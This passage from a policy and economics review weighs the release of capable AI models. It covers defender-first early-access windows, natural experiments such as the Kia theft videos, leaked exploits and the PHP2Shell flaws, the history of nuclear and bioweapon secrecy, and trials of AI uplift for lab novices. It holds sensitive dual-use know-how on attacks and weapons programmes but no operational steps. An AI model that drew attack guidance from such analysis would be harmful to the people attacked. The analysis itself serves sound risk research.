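| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |

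In this model, the patch tends to come before the exploit if both sides have GPT-4o, but after it if both have Mythos Preview. A defender-first window can put the defender ahead again. If the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the patch takes 10 weeks and the exploit takes 12. For two flaws, the best window is 24 rounds, or about 168 days, which lowers attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27 and raises the defender's welfare by 3.48. For a single flaw, the best window is 12 rounds.

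Landolt and colleagues argue that equal access leads to more attacks because defenders must complete more steps than attackers. Another cause, judging by their figures, is that newer models have improved more at attack than at defence. From GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the weekly chance of writing an exploit rises from 4% to 26%, more than sixfold, while the chance of writing a patch rises from 9% to 31%. The exploit now comes before the patch on average, but if every chance had quadrupled, the patch would still have come first.

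The evidence for that is weak, because nobody measured these chances. Landolt and colleagues asked five AI personas, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, to estimate them from test results. All five ran on GPT-5.1. When the calculations were repeated with estimates varied by as much as the personas disagreed, a defender-first window was the best policy 80% to 95% of the time. But personas running on one model are likely to share its errors, so their disagreement probably understates the real uncertainty.

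The length of the window is even less certain. It depends on what each week of delay costs the laboratory, and there are no public data on that cost. Landolt and colleagues chose a cost for which the best window is neither zero nor the longest possible, and they warn against reading 168 days as a precise recommendation.

### Comparing the two models

In both models, at their starting values, a defender-first window does better than immediate release or withholding the model for good. In both, defenders must also turn early access into protection that people use. In one extension, Commey lets attackers and defenders differ in how quickly they can use newly released weights. Immediate release with safeguards then beats the window only if defenders are quicker than sophisticated attackers, which fits the patching race. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access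 to Mythos Preview, was a window of this kind.

The models differ most over what attackers can do during the window. Landolt and colleagues assume that the attacker remains one generation behind until the laboratory releases the model to everyone. At Commey's starting rate of 0.95 per year, sophisticated attackers have a 35% chance of finding a substitute within 168 days. If they needed only three months on average, the chance would be 84%, and most of the defender's advantage would disappear early.

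One measurement suggests that this concern is serious. Commey cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A 168-day window lasts about five and a half months, so a competitor's open-weight model might give attackers a substitute around the time the window closes, or sooner. Attackers may have to wait longer than the gap between release dates, though, because they also need hardware to run the model. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 specialized chips, a rival complement that many attackers and small defenders lack.

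Landolt and colleagues include only one attacker, so their game can't show what happens when public release brings in thousands of opportunistic ones. This probably makes immediate release look better than it should. Commey includes opportunistic attackers but ignores how patches help attackers. In Landolt and colleagues' game, when there are two flaws and users are slow to install patches, the attacker can get more than half of its exploits by working backwards from a patch.

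Both models also simplify the defenders. In the game, a single defender gets early access and writes the patches for everyone. Commey more realistically allows for selected defenders who protect only part of what the public could. The volunteer whose program the hospitals depend on gains nothing from an early-access window unless the volunteer is on the list of selected defenders, and a laboratory choosing that list may prefer its best customers. Commey also points out that a laboratory may restrict a model to protect its subscription income, or release it to attract users while others suffer the misuse. Like the vendor in the model by Arora, Telang and Xu, the laboratory bears only some of the losses its decision causes.

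Neither model measures how long real attackers or defenders take to find a substitute, how many attackers a release newly enables, or how long defenders need to turn access into installed protection. Some of this could be measured if laboratories recorded when each early recipient finished patching and security agencies recorded which AI models attackers used. Until such records exist, the theoretical models can show which facts a release decision depends on, but not whether a particular AI model should be open or closed.

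Both also work best for software, where a patch can remove a flaw completely. If defenders cannot prepare a remedy, as Shevlane and Dafoe observed of HIV vaccines, μ is close to zero, and even a long window mainly postpones the danger.

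## Natural experiments with published attack methods

Nobody has yet measured how many new attackers a released AI model creates, but researchers have counted attacks using some older methods that became public on a known date. These cases are natural experiments, meaning events that changed conditions for some people or things but not others, without researchers arranging them.

### The car-theft videos

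In June 2022, short videos about stealing certain Kia and Hyundai cars spread across TikTok and YouTube. Most of these cars lacked an engine immobilizer, a device that stops the engine from starting unless the right key is nearby. The videos came from a loose group of Milwaukee teenagers who called themselves the Kia Boys.

In an October 2024 draft, *Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime*, Rollins counted monthly thefts of the vulnerable cars and of all other cars in 60 large US cities from January 2021 to August 2023. The other cars are the comparison group because weaker policing or a worse economy should affect thefts of both kinds. The two counts moved in parallel until June 2022. Thefts of the vulnerable cars then rose by more than 600% relative to the others, from about 10 a month in an average city to about 75. They kept growing for about eight months before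 levelling off. The increase amounted to about 64,000 extra thefts over 15 months.

Rollins puts the cost to victims at $210 million, using an earlier estimate of $3,700 per theft. Multiplying that estimate by 64,000 thefts gives $237 million, so the $210 million figure is approximate.

Google searches for "Kia Boys" jumped around 1 June, a month before searches for "Kia theft" did, which suggests that people weren't looking up the videos because thefts were already rising. Rollins also used counts of Facebook friendships to find the cities with the closest ties to Milwaukee. Those cities had 55% more thefts than the less connected cities, as we would expect if the videos caused the thefts. The gap shrank after the first six months, which makes sense if the videos eventually reached people everywhere.

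The harm would be smaller if the thieves had switched from other crimes. Rollins checked this with records from 825 police departments. In the more connected cities, car thefts of all kinds rose 22% relative to the less connected cities, and no other major type of crime fell. Thefts of other makes rose slightly too, perhaps because the police were overstretched.

Most of these thefts had a single victim, but some did wider harm. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025) links thefts of these cars in Minneapolis in 2022 to five homicides, 13 shootings, 36 robberies and 265 motor accidents. Some of those crimes might have happened anyway with another car, and a few extra in one city would barely change Rollins's averages.

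### Instructions and fame

The videos taught a method, but they also showed teenagers that stealing a car could win them an audience. In the more connected cities, arrests for car theft rose by 27% among minors and 33% among people aged 18 to 25, relative to the less connected cities. Among people aged 31 to 35 there was no clear change. Rollins concludes that attention from peers was probably the main reward. But the arrest figures are noisy, especially for minors, and the age pattern could also arise because young people spend more time on the platforms where the videos spread. The study design can't separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the attention. A dull written manual with the same instructions might have led to far fewer thefts, so the 600% figure is a poor guide to the effect of information alone.

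Some people already knew the method before June 2022. Rollins left Milwaukee, Denver and Los Angeles out of the main comparison because thefts there had risen earlier, apparently as thieves learned the method from one another. Publicity brought it to people elsewhere who might never have come across it otherwise, a danger that Lewis and colleagues had warned of in biology.

Fortune (2023) reported that Hyundai worked with TikTok and other platforms to remove the videos, but others kept appearing and new waves of thefts followed.

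### A slow and partial repair

Hyundai and Kia began offering a software update in February 2023, eight months after the videos spread. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) uses insurance claims to compare cars that received the update with eligible cars that did not. Theft claims were 46% lower for the updated cars, and claims for the loss of a whole car were 52% lower. Vandalism claims were 50% higher, probably because thieves damaged cars they then failed to start. The institute adjusted for factors including the driver's age, the state and the model, but owners who get the update may also park more carefully, which could explain some of the difference in thefts.

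By December 2024, theft claims for the eligible cars had fallen by about 70% from their mid-2023 peak, although only about 40% of those cars had the update. Making 40% of cars 46% less likely to be stolen would by itself cut total thefts by only about 18%, so most of the decline must have another cause. Claims also fell for cars without the update, and the institute suggests that thieves were losing interest in these models or had heard that many were now protected. The instructions were no harder to find than before, so people can use knowledge less even though it is still public, particularly when fashion was part of its appeal.

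Cars eligible for the update still had 10 to 11 theft claims per 1,000 insured cars a year, compared with fewer than two for cars of the same age from all manufacturers (Collins 2025, *Hyundais and Kias Are Harder To Steal Now but Theft Crisis Isn’t Over*). Among eligible insured Kias, 67% had the update in the District of Columbia, compared with 27% in Alaska.

About a fifth of the affected cars could not take the update, and state prosecutors alleged that thieves often bypassed it on the rest. In December 2025 the companies agreed to offer every owner a metal guard for the ignition, which could cost more than $500 million. Owners were to learn of the offer in early 2026, more than three and a half years after the videos spread. In Saint Paul, according to the Minnesota Attorney General, Kias and Hyundais made up 5% of stolen vehicles in 2021, 33.5% in 2023 and still 22% in 2025.

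Building in the protection from the start works much better. Graham Farrell, of the University of Leeds, attributes three decades of falling car theft in the United States to the spread of immobilizers. In 2015, immobilizers were standard on only 26% of Hyundai and Kia model lines, compared with 96% of other manufacturers'. The videos were dangerous because millions of Hyundais and Kias lacked them.

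### Software flaws before and after disclosure

There are many more cases in software, because companies and researchers publish tens of thousands of flaws a year. A zero-day attack uses a flaw before the public knows about it.

In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software for zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws before they are publicly disclosed. They started with files known to exploit published flaws, then looked up when each file had first appeared on any of the computers. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average. Eleven of these had not been known as zero-days. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000.

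The pattern fits the idea that publishing an attack method spreads it from a few attackers to many. But Bilge and Dumitras selected flaws that attackers were already using, which were probably more useful than most. They also counted distinct malicious files, some of which may have been repackaged copies of the same attack. And disclosure is not random, since somebody may publish a flaw because attacks using it are spreading.

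Attackers use few published flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk 2026) tracked about 100,000 flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. By late October 2026, there was evidence that attackers had used roughly 1.6% of them.

| Maker of the software | Share of flaws exploited | Share of exploited flaws already in use when published | Median days from publication to first evidence |
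|---|---|---|---|
| Firms given early access to Claude Mythos Preview | 2.4% | 57% | 0 |
| 26 other large non-Chinese firms | 1.4% | 44% | 6 |
| Chinese firms | 1.6% | 25% | 175 |
| All other makers | 1.5% | 41% | 17 |

For the firms in the top row, attackers knew about more than half of the exploited flaws before publication. Those attackers did not learn of the flaws from publication, though others may have. The long delay for Chinese firms is probably due to slower detection, since their exploited flaws are mostly in home routers and cameras, which fewer security teams monitor.

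### How fast attacks follow

Estimates of the time from disclosure to attack differ widely. Charrier and Weiner, of the security company Mandiant, reported an average of five days for flaws disclosed in 2023. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median of 298 days in public records (*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, 2026).

Much of the gap comes from delays in recording exploitation. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. For 2,401 of them, the earliest date was the day a catalogue listed the flaw as exploited, which might be years after the first attack. Only 875 dates came from direct observation, such as an attack on a decoy computer. The 298-day figure excludes dates on which a catalogue added a large backlog, but it still includes many late listings.

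Errors in such records can change the conclusion. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first attempt, a data collector had recorded the publication of demonstration code as an attack, which affected 40% of the dates. Correcting this cut the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86. Claims that attackers are getting faster are therefore weak unless the dates come from observed attacks. Repair records are even less complete, with dated patches for only 590 of the 3,758 flaws.

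### More disclosures without a measured rise in attacks

Mosk also studied what happened when some firms suddenly published many more flaws. After Project Glasswing began in spring 2026, the large US firms that took part more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms excluded. The US firms did not take longer to repair reported flaws.

The number of flaws that attackers used did not change detectably. Of the flaws that these firms disclosed each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months, both before and after the launch. The amount of demonstration code did rise by about two thirds, roughly as much as disclosures did. Mosk's explanation is that attackers have limited time and choose the most profitable flaws, so disclosing more flaws doesn't necessarily lead to more attacks.

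That is quite different from the car thefts, where one famous trick attracted thousands of new thieves. The extra software flaws were mostly obscure and came with repairs. This is encouraging evidence for a defender-first window, but it covers only a few months. Because the numbers are small, Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise. The data also don't show how many users installed the repairs.

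The access also affected independent researchers, who earn rewards for finding flaws in other people's software. Those who had worked only on the selected firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code, so some of the benefit may have spread to firms without access. Part of the decline could be an older trend, because these researchers were already reporting gradually fewer flaws in the selected firms' code in 2025.

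### Mirai and the leaked Windows tool

An attacker with only a published flaw must still write a program to exploit it. Sometimes the finished program itself becomes public, and copying it is much more like copying an AI model's weights than exploiting a flaw from its description is.

Mirai was a program that took over poorly protected cameras and routers and used them to flood websites with traffic. One of its creators published the source code at the end of September 2016. Three weeks later, an attack using Mirai disrupted Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, and many users could not reach Twitter or Netflix for hours. In November a modified version knocked about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline. A British man who had not helped create Mirai later admitted to that attack. He had wanted to recruit the routers for an attack on a telephone company in Liberia.

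Mirai had carried out very large attacks before its code was public, so the dates alone can't show how many later attacks the release caused. Unlike the case of the cars, this one had no unaffected group of devices for comparison. It does show that strangers could start using a finished tool within weeks and adapt it to their own purposes.

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had come from the US National Security Agency. One of them exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched a month before. On 12 May the WannaCry ransomware used this tool to spread to more than 200,000 computers in some 150 countries, including some in British hospitals. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. On 27 June another program, NotPetya, used the same tool in an attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. The two governments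 blamed the Russian military, and the White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

North Korea's use of the tool didn't make it any harder for Russia to copy, so the tool was nonrival. The tool did lose some of its value, though, because WannaCry's victims and many others hurried to install the patch, which left fewer vulnerable targets.

The attackers behind WannaCry and NotPetya both had the resources of a state, yet both used a leaked tool that someone else had built. This suggests that even sophisticated attackers can gain from a leak if it saves them time or work. The patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck and for 105 days when NotPetya did. Installing it everywhere would have stopped much of WannaCry. It would have helped less against NotPetya, which also spread by stealing passwords and so reached some patched computers.

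### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A recent case involved PHP, a programming language that runs on an estimated 70% of websites, at a time when both attackers and defenders had capable AI. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in the language, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). Together, the flaws became known as PHP2Shell.

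News of them leaked before the patches were ready. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the patches, and reports mass activity shortly after the patches came out. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, describes a worldwide rush to install the patches. Rather than wait, the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026), and Japanese banks went offline.

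By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Germany's cybersecurity agency found the flaws harder to exploit than expected. By 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of mass exploitation. On 28 October Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls after attacks on targets in four countries.

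In the welfare sum, the number of attackers was very large, but each had a very low chance of success. Skill may have been the scarce complement, at least for the first week. But the publicity that alerted attackers also made defenders work unusually fast, so nobody knows how much damage a quieter leak would have done. A week is also too short to judge the total harm, since attackers can keep using old flaws wherever people neglect to install repairs. The repair was also incomplete, and on 23 November a related flaw reopened a similar route for attackers (Arghire 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*).

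### Why these methods fail for rare disasters

The car thefts and the two uses of the Windows tool are good evidence that one release can serve many attackers, and that defenders may take months or years to protect everyone even when a repair exists. They provide much less evidence about methods that could cause a catastrophe.

Rollins could measure the effect of the videos because car theft was already common and the number of thefts rose by tens of thousands. Suppose instead that publishing a method doubles the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. The chance of an epidemic over the next 15 months would be only about 0.25%, so observers would almost certainly see none and might wrongly conclude that publication had been harmless.

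Even a long period without a disaster is limited evidence that the risk is low. If disasters of some kind happen once every 20 years on average, there is still about a 5% chance of none in 60 years, so 60 quiet years can't confidently rule out that rate. The record is even less informative if the method became public only recently.

Catastrophes also leave no comparison group, so the effect of sharing an attack method is hardest to measure where sharing is most dangerous. Thieves who learned the trick for Kias left most other cars alone, so Rollins could use those cars to estimate what would have happened without the videos. An epidemic would spread even to cities where nobody had seen the method, so those cities couldn't serve as a comparison.

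Averages can mislead even where attacks are frequent. Attackers used 15 of the 18 zero-day flaws that Bilge and Dumitras found against fewer than 1,000 computers each in their data, and used the other three to infect thousands or millions. Counting exploited flaws gives NotPetya the same weight as a nuisance attack on a small website. If most of the harm comes from a few extreme cases, a study of typical cases will underestimate that harm, however many cases it includes.

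Generalizing from these cases can also exaggerate the danger. A teenager who watched a car-theft video needed almost nothing else, and a criminal who downloaded Mirai needed little more than a computer and some skill. Making a disease agent takes far more than instructions, so using the 600% rise in car thefts to predict the misuse of biological weapons would ignore the obstacles that may matter most.

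## Case histories of secrecy, leaks and failed replication

An almost perfect leak of a nuclear weapon design gives some idea of how large those obstacles can be. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, gave a Soviet courier a description and detailed diagram of the bomb that would destroy Nagasaki. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, Stalin gave their work top priority, and they decided to copy the American design. They still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to make the original.

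### Skill that nobody wrote down

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied this case and others in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and therefore copy, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, because most people who can do it couldn't explain how, and children don't learn it from a list of instructions.

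The founders of Los Alamos expected explicit knowledge to be nearly enough to build a bomb. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, five of them secretaries. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a friend not to bother joining, because designing the bomb would be easy once the nuclear material was available. Less than three years later the technical staff had grown to about 3,000, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had taken for granted.

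Britain had a better start than the Soviet Union, since more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and could write a manual from memory. In 1944 its planners had imagined an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by the start of 1952 the programme employed over 5,000, more than 1,000 of them on weapons. Britain took five years to build a bomb, and the one it tested differed significantly from the one it had set out to copy. According to US officials, China later gave Pakistan a detailed design that had already worked in a test, and Pakistan still needed several years to master it. One official remarked that having such a design does not guarantee success on the first try.

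These delays are weaker evidence than they look, because each country also had to produce its own nuclear material, and MacKenzie and Spinardi could not tell how long the design work alone would have taken. Every country after the United States seems to have succeeded in its first test, so written physics and ordinary engineering skill must have given them much of what they needed. Tacit knowledge also seems to have mattered less in moving from atomic to thermonuclear weapons. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first thermonuclear one, while the Soviet Union took four, Britain five, China three and France eight.

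MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who insisted that even their best computer programs could not replace experienced judgement. Many of the designers had a motive for saying so, since they were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. But colleagues who favoured a ban didn't deny that judgement mattered.

Only a limited claim survives these doubts. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the two sociologists allowed that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, but held that each new group has to relearn the practical skill, either from people who have it or by trial and error. Using the nonrival design therefore also requires skill, teams and equipment, which are rival. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, adds processing plants, money and institutions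 able to manage a large construction project.

### Biological programmes

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, concludes that biological weapons programmes are slow and expensive, and rarely achieve what was expected of them, however much their sponsors spend. Many people have assumed that such weapons are much easier to develop, because so much of the science is public. She interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and searched the archives of state and terrorist programmes. Living organisms behave unpredictably because they are sensitive to their surroundings and to how people handle them, so experience matters more than it does with inert materials.

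Having the right experts did not guarantee success either. The book's chapter on the American programme is subtitled "scientific progress, operational failure", and the one on the Soviet programme "failed integration". In a 2012 article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributed the outcome to intangible factors, including organization and management, that decide whether a programme can use the information and expertise it has gathered. Scientists learn much by working alongside one another and comparing what went wrong, which is hard for a group that is hiding from the police. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, had earlier tried to use biological weapons and failed.

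A weapons programme can fall short of its sponsor's expectations and still be dangerous. An army wants a weapon that works reliably on a battlefield, but a terrorist might settle for much less. Military programmes that fell short are therefore a poor guide to the minimum skill needed to start an epidemic.

### Whether machines can supply the skill

Machines can also take over skilled work. At Los Alamos, groups of women with mechanical calculators worked through sums that a cheap computer can now do. MacKenzie and Spinardi considered this objection and thought that Iraq had come close to testing it. From the mid-1970s, Iraq searched the literature thoroughly, acquired relevant software and bought much of its equipment from Western companies. It still had no bomb in 1991, and one assessment blamed a lack of skilled personnel. Israel had also bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, so the shortage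 of skill was not the only cause.

In a podcast summarized by George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley similarly argued that AI does not remove the barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve.

The Iraqi case fits that argument, but the equipment Iraq bought did not provide expert advice on how to use it. Such advice was scarce even at Los Alamos, where physicists stuck on a problem outside their specialism got much of their help from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a British authority on the motion of fluids. An AI model might give equally good advice to anyone with a copy. If it could also work out why an experiment had failed, or run automated equipment, more of the skill would become copyable, though whatever people can learn only through hands-on practice would stay rival. We can't tell from old weapons programmes how much skill that would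 be, so researchers have begun trials of AI advice.

### What wartime secrecy cost

If attackers need more than knowledge, secrecy may achieve less than its supporters hope. Secrecy also restricts the use of existing knowledge, and Arrow regarded any such restriction as a waste. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, measured part of that waste using American patents from the Second World War.

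From July 1940 the US patent office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret, and from 1941 anyone who disobeyed risked two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly 1 in 25 applications, in fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It cancelled nearly all the orders still in force on 30 November 1945. An invention from 1940 might therefore have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for a few months, although officials had apparently judged both by the same standard.

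Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, which would have skewed a simple comparison of secret and public patents. Gross therefore compared each secret patent with public ones of the same type and year, then looked at whether the gap changed with the length of the secrecy. He measured follow-on invention by whether later patents cited the earlier one. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940. Inventions that officials had considered for secrecy but left public showed no such pattern.

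Long secrecy reduced follow-on work mostly for a few years. Patents filed three or four years after the original were less likely to cite inventions that had been kept secret for a long time, but the difference faded among later patents, so inventors had not permanently forgotten the ideas.

Gross found no effect of secrecy on citations among government contractors. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, so secrecy may do less harm when selected people can still exchange what they know. But the contractors differed from other firms in many ways, including having a guaranteed customer.

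Secrecy also changed what firms worked on. The more of a firm's wartime applications in a field were secret, the less likely it was to patent in that field after the war, and this lasted until at least 1960. Some firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross thinks large firms would then have reacted more than small ones, and the effect was strongest among small firms. Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 product catalogues included almost none of the chemical terms from secret patents, compared with about 10% of comparable terms from other patents.

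To test whether the orders kept the technology out of view, Gross traced words that first entered patent titles during the war, as "radar" did in an application of March 1942. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common in books and other patents than words from public ones. In 1945 the use of words from secret patents jumped, and it stayed higher for at least a decade. This is good evidence that the public didn't see the inventions, though other kinds of wartime censorship probably helped. The method can't detect spying, because secrets passed by spies, such as Fuchs's diagram, could leak without appearing in books.

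Gross's results don't cover the most dangerous inventions, because the mass cancellation did not apply to the atomic bomb project's patents and he had to leave them out. He also couldn't estimate the total loss. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, which suggests that the damage to invention as a whole may have been limited. Nobody has measured what Germany or Japan would have gained from reading the patents, so the study shows that secrecy did some harm but not whether the benefit outweighed it.

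### The physicists' pact of 1939

Patent officials could threaten inventors with prison, but the physicists who first worried about an atomic bomb had to rely on persuasion. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructed what happened from letters and interviews.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933 when he learned in New York in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split. If each split released enough neutrons, the particles that cause the splitting, the reaction could sustain itself. Szilard wanted to keep evidence of this from Germany. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought a chain reaction unlikely and replied "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the rival group in Paris, that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and the French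 published their discovery that splitting uranium does release neutrons.

In March the Columbia group found the same thing, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold its papers back. Szilard's circle then proposed a wider pact under which physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed to support the pact. Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

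Joliot refused to join the pact in early April. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. The French might also lose funding for work on nuclear power if others published first. A mistaken American press release had led them to think the main result was already out. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account, Smyth instead blamed the refusal on a letter in an American journal.

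The pact then collapsed, as one would expect from the unilateralist's curse. On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. The estimate prompted scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to alert their governments.

A second attempt at secrecy went better. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but a senior colleague persuaded him to agree. Later that year German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon would not work. They turned to a much scarcer material and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

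It might also have changed very little, since repeating the German measurement could have exposed the error, and a reactor was still a long way from a bomb. Secrecy also kept the American result from British and French scientists, who thought carbon unpromising too and could have learned otherwise from it.

In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a revealing paper because they had not seen its connection with weapons. The paper drew protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee before printing them. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so authors would not lose credit. Within weeks the committee fully controlled what American journals printed on the subject, without government involvement. By then France was falling, and several scientists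 who had opposed censorship a few months earlier had changed their minds. It is unclear whether the committee would have succeeded without the war.

### The bird flu papers

In autumn 2011, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus rarely infects people and does not spread easily among them. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made a form that could spread through the air between ferrets.

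In December the board recommended that the journals leave out the details. Its members wrote that "the harm exceeded the benefits of publication", in a comment quoted by The Scientist's *Federal Biosecurity Panel Speaks*. They compared harm and benefits without putting figures on either. Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* describes separate fears that terrorists might use the information and that more laboratories might take up the work, making an accident more likely.

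The need for tacit knowledge weakens the first fear more than the second. Someone without training would struggle to follow even a complete paper, but professional virology laboratories already have the skill and equipment, and they were the most likely to repeat the experiments.

Supporters of publication replied that H5N1 might evolve the same ability in nature, and that health officials needed to know what to look for. Many scientists also objected to any control over what they published. Kawaoka pointed out that his virus had not killed the ferrets. Withholding two papers might have achieved little, because the board learned during its review that similar work was close to publication, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* (2012).

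The journals *Nature* and *Science* agreed in principle to shorten the papers, but only if the US government set up a mechanism for handling the omitted details. Before any shortened version appeared, the researchers revised their papers and presented more data. On 30 March 2012 NSABB reversed its advice, voting unanimously for publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's. The government accepted the new advice in April, and both papers appeared by the end of June.

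Six members, a third of the board, still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper as it stood, after reading the same evidence as the majority. The March vote can be cited against either decision, because it reversed the one made in December but drew six dissents. As with other rare disasters, years without misuse of the papers won't show which decision was right.

### Secrets that nobody studies

Weart remarked that attempts to keep secrets are by nature hard to observe. Historians could reconstruct the pact of 1939 because it failed, and the censorship of 1940 because the United States later revealed the bomb. Two of the wartime cryptography applications in Gross's records stayed secret until 2000.

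Suppose governments keep 100 dangerous findings secret and 10 of them leak. Historians can write about all 10 leaks, but perhaps only 5 of the 90 secrets that held. In their sample, two thirds of the secrets leaked, although the true rate was 10%.

The record of attackers has similar gaps. A group that read the published science, tried for a month and gave up would probably leave nothing for a historian to find, so the known cases may overstate how far attackers usually get. Programmes that succeeded and stayed hidden would have the opposite effect. South Africa, for example, built nuclear weapons and admitted it only in 1993.

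Case histories are much better at showing how something can happen than how likely it is. They show that one refusal can break a pact, that one unpublished measurement can leave a rival with a false result, and that a competent team with the right drawings can still need years to use them. But MacKenzie and Spinardi had only nine national programmes to compare, several of them secret and some helped by others. That is too few to work out p, the probability in the welfare sum that the next group with the instructions will succeed.

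## Trials and expert forecasts of how much AI helps an attacker

Controlled trials can measure how much AI changes a probability like p, an attacker's chance of success. Researchers give similar people the same task, let only some of them use AI, and compare the two groups' success rates. They can't run such a trial with a real weapon, so they choose harmless tasks that require some of the same skills. In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* described the research as young, often speculative and limited in its methods, but better evidence became available in 2026.

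### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience with the techniques involved. They randomly assigned 77 to work with AI and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models of the time, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

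Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff told them what to achieve but not how. The three main tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the chance of success by about three quarters, multiplied it by 2.6, or had any effect in between.

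AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group 69% grew the cells, against 55% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also grew them about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

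### How much a null result rules out

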